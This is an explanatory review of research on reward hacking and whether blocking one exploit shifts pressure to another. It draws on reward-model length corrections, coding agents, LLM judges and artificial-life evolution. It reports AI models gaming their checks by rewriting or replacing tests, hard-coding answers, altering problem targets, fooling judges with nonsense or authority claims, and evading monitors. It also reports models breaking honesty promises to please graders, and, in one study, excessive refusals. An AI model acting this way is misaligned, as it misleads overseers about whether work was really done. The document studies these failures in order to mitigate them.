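
### What a fixed set of answers can't show

The opening section's theorem about fixed collections of answers uses the same calculation with a third feature, true quality. The score is length plus confidence plus quality, and the correction removes length. In the fixed collection, the three features are uncorrelated. The four starting models differ only in how length varies with the other two features in their own answers. The results below are for b = 1.

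| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

None of these differences shows up in the fixed collection, because nothing in it depends on the starting model. Adding more answers or features to it doesn't help.

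Lamparth and colleagues use a covariance of +0.5 where the table has −0.5, so confidence falls by 0.5 in their examples of contaminated success and substitution. Their definition allows this. The proof also works with the table's sign, and only that version includes a case where one bias replaces another in the ordinary sense.

The theorem also depends on the fixed collection differing from the starting model's own answers. If the evaluator samples answers from the starting model and knows b, they can weight each answer by e^(score/b) and estimate the effects of training in advance. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers so rare that the sample contains few of them.

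Fixed tests can still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and co-authors trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of choosing the best of several answers and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use such a test to discard poor reward models, but not to confirm that a particular correction worked.

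The companion theorem's test compares models trained with and without the correction, and it follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes. Because of sampling error, developers have to decide how small a change to treat as zero. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the test with at least two starting models from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

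True quality is hard to measure, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues use TriviaQA accuracy, so the result counts as harmful substitution. If they had used MMLU accuracy, which stayed the same, it would have counted as neutral. The choice of which biases to track matters just as much. A separate audit of the same Skywork reward model found ten features that it rewarded and a stronger AI judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. The experiment tracked none of these, so pressure on them could have changed unnoticed.

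### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections for length bias on five reward models. Huang and co-authors' 2025 calibration fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Fein and co-authors' 2026 probe finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, then removes it.

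For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This form of optimization, called best-of-N selection, requires no further training. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

After calibration, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the AlpacaEval answers, but rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure can be misleading because it also reflects differences between prompts. If difficult prompts tend to get long answers and low scores, for example, the pooled correlation can be near zero even though the longer answer to each prompt scores higher.

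The table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rates compare the chosen answers with those the uncorrected reward model chose, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
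| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

All three Skywork models preferred longer answers before calibration and shorter ones after it. On the mathematics problems, all five reward models preferred longer answers after calibration, and all except DeBERTa did so more strongly than before. When the Allen model chose the answers, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the probe reduced the size of the correlation for all five models, but the Allen model's choices still got worse.

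Most of the changes in win rate are small. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting for calibration, although its developers report better results on RewardBench with a stronger one. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the probe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The results show that a correction can pass its own check and still fail when someone uses it to select answers. But the researchers measured only length bias in these tests, so the results can't show whether pressure moved to confidence, flattery or anything else.

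### Thirty earlier corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward models and related training methods. In five, including the two whose corrections they had tested themselves, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better quality after training or selection but didn't measure enough other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers of the model trained on the corrected reward.

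None of the papers therefore provides the evidence needed to certify a successful correction. The missing measurements don't mean that the corrections moved pressure elsewhere, and some may have worked well. The standard is demanding, and even a paper that met it could rule out substitution only among the biases on its list.

Some of the papers' results do suggest side effects. Bu and co-authors tested an older method that balances the training data by length. The resulting language model wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. An AI judge compared its answers with the uncorrected model's, preferring the corrected model's in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected model's in 45%. The lower preference could be due to overcorrection, which removes useful detail along with the padding. It could also be due to substitution, but nobody measured whether another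 bias had increased.

Lamparth and colleagues also discuss a closer parallel, in which Miao and co-authors applied a fixed length penalty to three other language models. Quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was that the models tended to refuse requests out of excessive caution, which the penalty didn't address. But Miao and co-authors gave examples of the refusals without comparing their frequency with a run that had no penalty, so the refusals might have increased anyway.

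The length-penalty experiment is therefore still the strongest evidence that correcting a reward can shift pressure to another feature during language-model training. It has the control runs that most earlier work lacks, but it used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Repeating it with larger models and more features would show how general the effect is.

One could correct several biases together. In the Gaussian calculation, removing the weights on both length and confidence stops both from shifting. Real reward models may also have biases toward other features, and bias estimates from a fixed collection of answers may not hold for the trained model's answers.

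Another approach works without naming the biases. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The resulting objective rewards a high proxy score but discourages unfamiliar exploits by penalizing behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. The penalty is larger when r is small.

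In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalizes distance from the reference policy. The guarantee depends on choosing a correlation that the true reward has. Like a quantilizer, the method can also hold back useful behaviour that is rare under the reference policy.

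## Coding agents: blocking one exploit

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for instance by replacing the tests with ones that accept anything. This kind of exploit is easier to study than a reward model's bias toward long answers, because researchers can block it completely and run the original tests separately to see whether the agent solved the problem. If they also track the other available exploits, they can tell whether the agent starts solving the problem or switches to another exploit.

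### Penalizing every known exploit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment around an arithmetic game. A model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by making the test accept anything, or by changing the numbers or the target to fit an expression it has already found. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers also check each answer against the original problem, but ordinary training never uses that true score.

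The penalty experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on roughly 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems, always by rewriting the test. A 3-billion-parameter model given reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning cheated on 61%, always by changing the target, although both exploits were available to both models.

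The researchers then repeated the larger model's reinforcement learning with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for cheating. An honest solution received a reward of 1, a cheating solution received 1 − p, and a failed solution received 0. Cheating fell below 20%, and the true score recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better. Instructions not to touch the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter wording brought the true score down to zero. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true score reached about 0.78.

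Khalifa and colleagues also tested an exploit that the penalty didn't cover. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they showed the model a few of the tests, so it could hard-code the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were hard-coded before any training, 38% after training without a penalty and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On a harder set of problems from the website LeetCode, the penalty cut the rate from 14% to 3%. These drops are evidence against the idea that penalizing one exploit always moves the pressure to another.

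This is evidence that pressure doesn't automatically move elsewhere, but the training left few other exploits for it to move to. The penalty applied whether the model changed the test or the problem, and hard-coded answers earn nothing in the arithmetic game. A stricter experiment would penalize only changes to the test file and check whether the larger model then starts changing the target, as the smaller one did.

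The penalty's effect should also depend on how often the model can solve the problem. Suppose p is 0.75, so cheating still earns 0.25. If half the answers in a GRPO group are honest solutions and half cheat, the average reward is 0.625 and the update discourages cheating. If half cheat and the rest fail, the average and standard deviation are both 0.125. The cheating answers get an advantage of +1, the same as with no penalty, so this penalty doesn't discourage cheating on problems the model never solves.

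### When honest work pays too little

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes an exploit that fades and then comes back. Nobody changed anything during these runs, so the exploit's return was not a response to a fix in the reward. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems in an environment where a model's code could replace the function that runs the tests.

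For about the first 10 steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own solutions failed. For the next 15 or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that can't fail. The same sequence appeared with all five random seeds. "Rebound" here means a return to the same exploit in a form that works.

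Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned too little reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to cheating. They also limited how many correct answers could count toward each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar with Qwen3-4B and the same kind of exploit. They ran ten seeds for each condition and left the loophole open throughout. When the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, all ten runs ended in cheating. When it could solve 49%, only six did, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so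 the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit.

In the same study, strong, frequent penalties stopped cheating more often than weak or rare ones did, and more often than dropping suspicious answers from training. But penalizing what a monitor flags can lead the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Slightly extending the paper's calculation shows why the success rate matters. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, and passing the tests earns another 3. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with random errors, deducts 3 points from any answer it flags. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. If the model solves 35% of the problems, which was typical when cheating broke out, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At a success rate of 20%, an honest attempt is also worth 0.8, so the penalty no longer favours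 honesty.

Wu and Tang's own remedy is to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly an answer is associated with taking a shortcut, then reduce the answer's reward accordingly. The table gives results on LeetCode test problems. They measured test replacement with the loophole open and honest solutions with it closed.

| Model | Training | Replaced the tests | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
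| Phi-4-mini | Loophole open | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole open, reduced reward for shortcuts | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole open | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole open, reduced reward for shortcuts | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The models recovered most of their lost ability, which suggests that they didn't switch to another exploit on a large scale. But the researchers counted only one exploit, replacing the tests, so they could have missed a small shift.

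### Blocking one exploit among several

The closest study to a direct test of relocation uses mathematics problems instead of code. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers studied 14 kinds of trick. The small model almost never used them on its own, so before this training the researchers fine-tuned it on data that included examples of each.

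They predicted which trick would take over from the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start of training:

initial yield = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

In one run, the model claimed authority for the correctness of 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. With 256 answers per step, the trick's initial yield was about 3.3 accepted answers per step. The judge accepted another trick 90% of the time, but only 0.59% of answers used it, for a yield of about 1.4. The first trick took over. In all 12 main runs where any trick took over, the one with the highest initial yield did so first.

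Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with the same starting model, judge and seed, but automatically rejected one trick in each. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, which was not the one that had taken over. The trick that had taken over before did so again. In the other two, they blocked the trick that had taken over, and a different one took over 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

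The second pair shows relocation, at least in which trick took over first. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so the tricks compete. Suppose the leading trick fills most of a group and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The average reward is then about 0.6, and a weaker trick with a 50% acceptance rate earns less than average. If the researchers block the leader and the average stays near 0.2, the weaker trick earns well above average and keeps spreading. Blocking the leader therefore helps the weaker trick spread by removing its competitor, without changing its initial acceptance rate.

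Blocking one exploit therefore needn't lead to another. In the main runs, no trick with an initial yield below 1.92 took over within the 300 steps. If only one trick starts above such a level, blocking it might end the exploitation. No trick took over in the 12 main runs on easy problems, where honest answers already earned many rewards and a successful trick gained less over the group average.

That threshold isn't a safe limit, though. In some later runs, which had only two planted tricks, a trick with an initial yield between 0.89 and 1.46 replaced the first winner without any block, because the judge accepted it more often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes such adaptation to a fixed evaluator from adaptation after someone repairs the evaluator.

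The evidence for relocation comes from only two runs of a small model with planted tricks, but competition between tricks probably matters for coding agents too. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models had three exploits available. After training, one mainly used an exploit involving a test configuration file, while another mainly made the program exit early. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. When one exploit dominates, low rates for the others may only mean that it has crowded them out. Rates measured before the dominant exploit is blocked would then underestimate how much the others could replace it.

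A fix can also fail because the optimizer keeps using the same exploit in a different form instead of moving to a new one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated institutions that repeatedly patched their rules over 100 rounds of training. The count of loopholes kept rising, but many later outputs used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patches. The patches restricted how the exploit could look but didn't remove the reward for it.

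### What a test on coding agents needs

None of the coding experiments above closed one exploit, left others open and tracked them all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit that could make such an experiment possible. Each type of exploit has its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker shows whether a solution really works. The easiest exploits need only a particular comment in the code, while the hardest are difficult for good open models to find. One of the project's questions is how much it helps to remove the easy exploits and leave the difficult ones.

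Testing for relocation would require at least three sets of runs. One would leave every exploit open, another would close the dominant exploit, and a third would close one that the model rarely used. Each set would need several seeds, with the rate of every exploit recorded throughout. The third set, like the first pair of runs by Lyu and colleagues, would show whether closing an exploit that is rarely or never used changes anything.

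Some problems should also have checkers with two or more flaws. If a checker has only one flaw and the researchers fix it, the model can't switch to another exploit on that problem. Any rise in cheating would have to appear on other problems, where it could reflect a more general change in behaviour. Developers who want a safe environment can instead try to fix every flaw. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repairing leaks until a dedicated attacking agent found no more.

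The runs with every exploit open must also produce enough cheating to study, and EleutherAI had trouble getting it. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless a prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest programming mistakes that weak tests missed. With so little cheating, closing an exploit could hardly show whether the pressure moves elsewhere.

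EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A model like GPT-OSS might therefore switch to another exploit more easily after one is blocked, though EleutherAI did not test this.

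### When a general tendency outlasts the fix

A model might learn one trick, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks for and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Closing a loophole ends the reward for the trick, but a reward-seeking model can still earn reward by producing whatever the repaired grader checks for.

Variety in training should favour the general tendency. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as the general tendency, and every rewarded update multiplies a behaviour's frequency by the same factor. If all the training happens in that environment, both grow by the same factor, say e⁶, or about 400, and the trick stays 100 times as common. If training divides the same number of updates evenly among ten environments, the general tendency still grows by a factor of about 400, but the trick earns rewards in only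 one of them and grows by a factor of e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8. The general tendency ends up more than twice as common as the trick.

Closing the loophole in that one environment then removes all of the reward for the trick, but at most a tenth of the reward for the general tendency. The second loss may be even smaller, because a reward-seeking model that has learned of the fix can solve the problem honestly and still earn full marks.

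*Physics of RL*, an online essay, develops a fuller toy model and similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.) also predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments. These predictions depend on the general strategy earning reward nearly everywhere. If it takes more effort or often relies on wrong guesses about the grader, a collection of separate tricks could still do better.

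In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking grew during a real training run. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

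An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other coding evaluations, the models' programming style also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as training went on. Similar documents about other parties' preferences had a fairly steady effect throughout training, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to every new belief.

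Training on exploits seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained with reinforcement learning, exploited the same tasks far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the rates as 13.9% and 0.6%, and cautions against assuming the same difference in other model families.

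These experiments show that a general tendency can grow, but not that it survives a particular fix, because nobody closed a loophole in them. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect that it would survive. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets high reward whether or not it shares the designers' aims, so training cannot penalize the tendency itself. After a fix, the model could behave well on the repaired task and still exploit a flaw elsewhere. If it would have exploited that flaw just as often without the fix, the fix would have exposed the tendency rather than relocated it.

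A shared tendency could also make several exploits decline together, as they did in Countdown-Code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) found further signs of such a tendency using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works. On programming tasks with deliberately impossible tests, Qwen3.5-27B cheated 27% of the time. The best steering methods cut this to 0–3%, with little or no loss of ability on solvable versions of the tasks. Vectors taken from programming also reduced cheating on tasks in ordinary language, once the researchers had adjusted the steering strength. Because no optimizer was running, these results can't show where the pressure would go under further training.

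## Artificial life: populations that reach a fitness plateau

Artificial life is a good place to study fitness plateaus because researchers can leave selection running on a population of computer programs long after the programs have mastered their environment. They can also save the population, replay it under different conditions and read every genome. On a plateau, selection may still act on traits that nobody was scoring, it may favour organisms that find another way to survive and reproduce, or it may run out of differences to act on.

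### How Tierra and Avida assign fitness

Tierra is a virtual computer full of programs that copy themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory that holds 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of free memory, copies itself there and starts again. Random errors change some of the copies. The programs take turns on the processor. Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, generally starting with the oldest and most error-prone.

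Tierra has no written score. A program's fitness is roughly the number of copies it makes before the reaper deletes it, which depends partly on its neighbours. The designer can still influence fitness by setting how many steps a program gets each turn. If every program gets the same number, short programs finish copying sooner, so selection favours small size. Size gives no advantage in itself if the number of steps is instead proportional to a program's length. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger* (1992).

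Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, adds an explicit objective. Its programs earn extra processor time by completing computational tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster (Standish, 2002, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*). The tasks are often logic functions such as NOT and AND. Once every program performs every rewarded task, that part of the objective is fully met, but a program can still gain by copying itself more efficiently.

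### Robustness on a plateau

Selection can favour some genotypes over others even when they all reproduce equally fast. Suppose a genome is three binary digits, and only 000, 001, 010 and 100 are viable. Each mutation flips one digit. Every mutation of 000 gives another viable genome, but only one of the three possible mutations of 001, 010 or 100 does.

An example population starts with 100 organisms of each kind. Each organism leaves one offspring, with a 10% chance of a flip at each digit and never more than one flip. The next generation has 100 copies of 000, with 70 from 000 parents and 10 from each of the other three genotypes. Each of those three has 80 copies, with 70 from its own kind and 10 from 000. The other 60 offspring die. The share of 000 among the survivors rises from 25% to 29%, and it eventually settles near 37%.

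Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out the general case. They treat equally fit genotypes as a network, connecting any two that differ by one mutation, and represent it as a matrix with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 otherwise. In a large population, the average number of viable neighbours approaches the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. For the example above, that is √3, or about 1.73, compared with 1.5 if the four genotypes were equally common. The result doesn't depend on the mutation rate or on how unfit the other genotypes are, provided they are much less fit and most of the population stays on the network.

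The shape of the network matters. If the viable genotypes were 000, 001, 011 and 010, each would have two viable neighbours, so none would have an advantage and the population would stay evenly spread.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory with simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long, which reproduced quickly only if they folded into a chosen shape. The network contained 51,028 sequences with an average of 12.0 viable neighbours. The theory predicted that evolving populations would reach an average of 15.7, and they did, whether they started from robust or fragile sequences. Populations also tend to enter a plateau through fragile genotypes, because these have the most neighbours outside it. This leaves more room for robustness to rise.

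The effect needs a population with enough variety. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, nearly all members have the same genotype at any given time. A viable mutant occasionally takes over by chance, but robust and fragile genotypes rarely compete, so the population drifts across the network without becoming unusually robust. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared when this product reached about 500. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same theory to laboratory experiments on proteins.

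The pressure toward robustness comes from losing offspring to mutation, which also happens before a population reaches the plateau. Until then, large differences in reproduction usually hide the effect. The plateau mostly exposes a pressure that was already there, as with the drift of neural networks at zero loss.

Robustness can even outweigh speed. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, describe a strain's growth rate as its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that remain viable. In one of their examples, strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but mutations harm it more. If μ is the average number of mutations per genome, the growth rates are

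A: 1.1 × e^(−0.4μ)

B: 1.0 × e^(−0.2μ)

At low mutation rates A grows faster. The two are equal when μ is about 0.48, and above that B wins.

Wilke and co-authors had tested this prediction using Avida in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) and called the effect "survival of the flattest". They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors in identical environments, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, they picked the 12 pairs in which the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In two of these pairs, it was more than 10 times as fast. They then made the two genotypes in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster genotype won when mutations were rare, and the slower one won when they were common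 enough.

The 2001 experiment provided a good comparison for the effect of mutation, but it did not involve satisfying or correcting an objective. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) comes closer. The study evolved 180 Avida populations with rewards for four logic tasks, then kept the 62 whose most common organism could do all four and so earned every available task reward. Among these organisms, those from populations with high mutation rates tended to be more robust. Population size had no direct effect on robustness. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) likewise found that lethal mutations became less frequent as a population evolved under a high mutation rate.

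Arguably, these populations hadn't fully reached a plateau. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (2011) argues that robustness is a component of fitness, just like copying speed, so the flattest are still the fittest. On this view, a population with equal copying speeds has saturated only one part of its objective. That seems right, and it means selection could start favouring robustness without its pressure moving to a new objective.

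### Programs that keep growing

In genetic programming, people evolve programs, represented as trees of instructions, to solve a problem. The system picks parents with good scores and makes a child by replacing a random branch of one with a random branch of the other, an operation called crossover. The trees often keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat.

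In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection, and found that selection caused the programs to grow. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Tackett had found in 1994 that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that programs didn't bloat when the system ignored fitness completely.

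It is less obvious why selection should favour long programs when length earns nothing. Langdon and Poli argued that once improvements become rare, the search mainly finds new programs that score the same as existing ones. There are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so the search drifts toward length. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists this explanation along with four others:

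- Inactive code protects a program, because crossover is more likely to hit a part that doesn't matter.
- Inactive code tends to sit in small branches near the bottom of the tree. Crossover can safely remove one of these and put a larger branch in its place.
- Changes deep in the tree do less harm, and the branches there are small, which has a similar effect.
- Crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs. These are too simple to score well, so selection removes them and the average rises.

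In all four of these, selection removes poor offspring, which tend to be small or to have lost a large branch. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, followed this process long after the programs had solved their problem, a logic function with 64 possible inputs. Each population had 500 programs. In one run, every program first got all 64 cases right at generation 312, but the trees kept growing for another 5,000 generations, until one hit the limit of a million nodes. At generation 500, a typical program had 16,831 instructions, of which only 141 affected its output.

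Saturation in these runs was almost complete. After generation 312, about two-thirds of generations contained at least one program that crossover had damaged. Damaged programs never had children, and 90% of them came from a main parent of below-average size, so removing them removed small trees. With 500 programs and parents chosen in tournaments of seven, a single damaged program affects about 14 of the 1,000 choices of a parent. This tiny pressure was enough to keep the trees growing over thousands of generations. When Langdon switched selection off, the average size rose and fell like a random walk.

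Growth can also stop itself. The working code stays about the same size, so crossover hits it less often as a tree gets bigger. Once a typical generation contains no damaged programs, selection has nothing to remove. Langdon estimated that this happens when a tree's size is roughly the population size times the size of the working code, or about 250,000 nodes for a population of 500.

To test the estimate, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no size limit. The estimate for these runs was about 25,000 nodes. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but average sizes later fell to at most 6% of those peaks. The median of the average sizes was about 42,500 nodes. Only two of the ten populations solved the problem, so most were stuck on a lower fitness plateau.

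These results seem to favour the explanations based on damaged offspring. If the greater number of long programs were enough to cause growth, the trees should have kept growing after the damage stopped. The results also count against the idea that the pressure moved elsewhere, because the trees grew fastest early in the run, before the population had solved the problem, and the pressure faded once it had.

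The type of score also matters. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), Langdon compared two problems over 600 generations. Program growth slowed in the problem with discrete scores as the population converged, but not in the one with continuous scores, probably because a continuous score can nearly always improve a little.

### Crowding and new niches

A plateau can also end because organisms find something else to live on. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a distinction from biology between performance innovations, which make an organism more efficient at what it already does, and niche innovations, which let it exploit something new. Crowding can shift selection from the first kind to the second.

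Suppose two resources, A and B, each arrive at a rate of 60 units per round. If 50 organisms share A and 10 share B, each user of A gets 1.2 units and each user of B gets 6. The success of A's users has lowered the reward for using A, so selection favours B until 30 organisms use each. But if 6,000 units of each resource arrive per round and no organism can use more than 10, every organism gets 10 however crowded A becomes. Selection then favours whichever resource takes less effort to use.

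Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, ran this experiment in Avida. In most earlier work, a task earned the same reward no matter how many organisms performed it. Chow and colleagues instead linked nine logic tasks to nine resources that organisms could use up. They varied the resource inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. The population was always 3,000, with no separate regions and no predators, and every run started with an organism that could perform none of the tasks.

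When resources were very scarce, the tasks weren't worth the effort, and the organisms lived on the basic energy they all received. At intermediate supply rates, the population split into as many as six species, each of which used at least one resource more than any other species did. When resources were most abundant, one species took over. It specialized in the simplest tasks, because these already supplied enough energy for every organism.

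This is the clearest case in artificial life of pressure moving elsewhere. The runs with abundant resources show what happens when crowding doesn't lower the reward, although the total amount of resources also differs. Chow and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by switching off mutation and reintroducing each species in small numbers. The rare species increased until it reached a stable share, as expected if being rare gives an advantage.

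The pressure increased the number of species at first, but this eventually levelled off, and a new species occasionally replaced two old ones. The environment contained nine resources, and once the organisms had divided these up, a new species could succeed only by displacing existing ones.

In Tierra, organisms can become resources for each other. The first parasites arose from very small changes. In one case, a single mutation made the marker at the start of the copying routine match the marker for the end of the program. The creature then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a nearby host's. When the allocation of processor time favoured small programs, parasites had an advantage over hosts, but only while hosts were common, because most parasites couldn't find a copying routine to use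 if hosts became rare.

Hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite with 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants came to depend on neighbours of the same kind to reproduce, and cheaters with 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation.

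Each of these strategies changed which traits were advantageous, an early example of the Red Queen dynamics discussed in the next section. But parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, so they didn't depend on a plateau. Small size was already an advantage, and parasitism was a more extreme way to achieve it.

Ray also tested whether parasites affect diversity. With evolution switched off, a community of 20 host sizes fell to the 8 smallest after 30 million instructions. When Ray added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind.

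### When innovation stops

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that most artificial-life systems tend to reach a nearly stable state fairly quickly and then produce nothing fundamentally new. Long runs of Ray's Tierra had quiet periods lasting 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, during which creatures about 80 instructions long dominated. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, communities of creatures 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray never saw these communities give way to much larger or smaller creatures.

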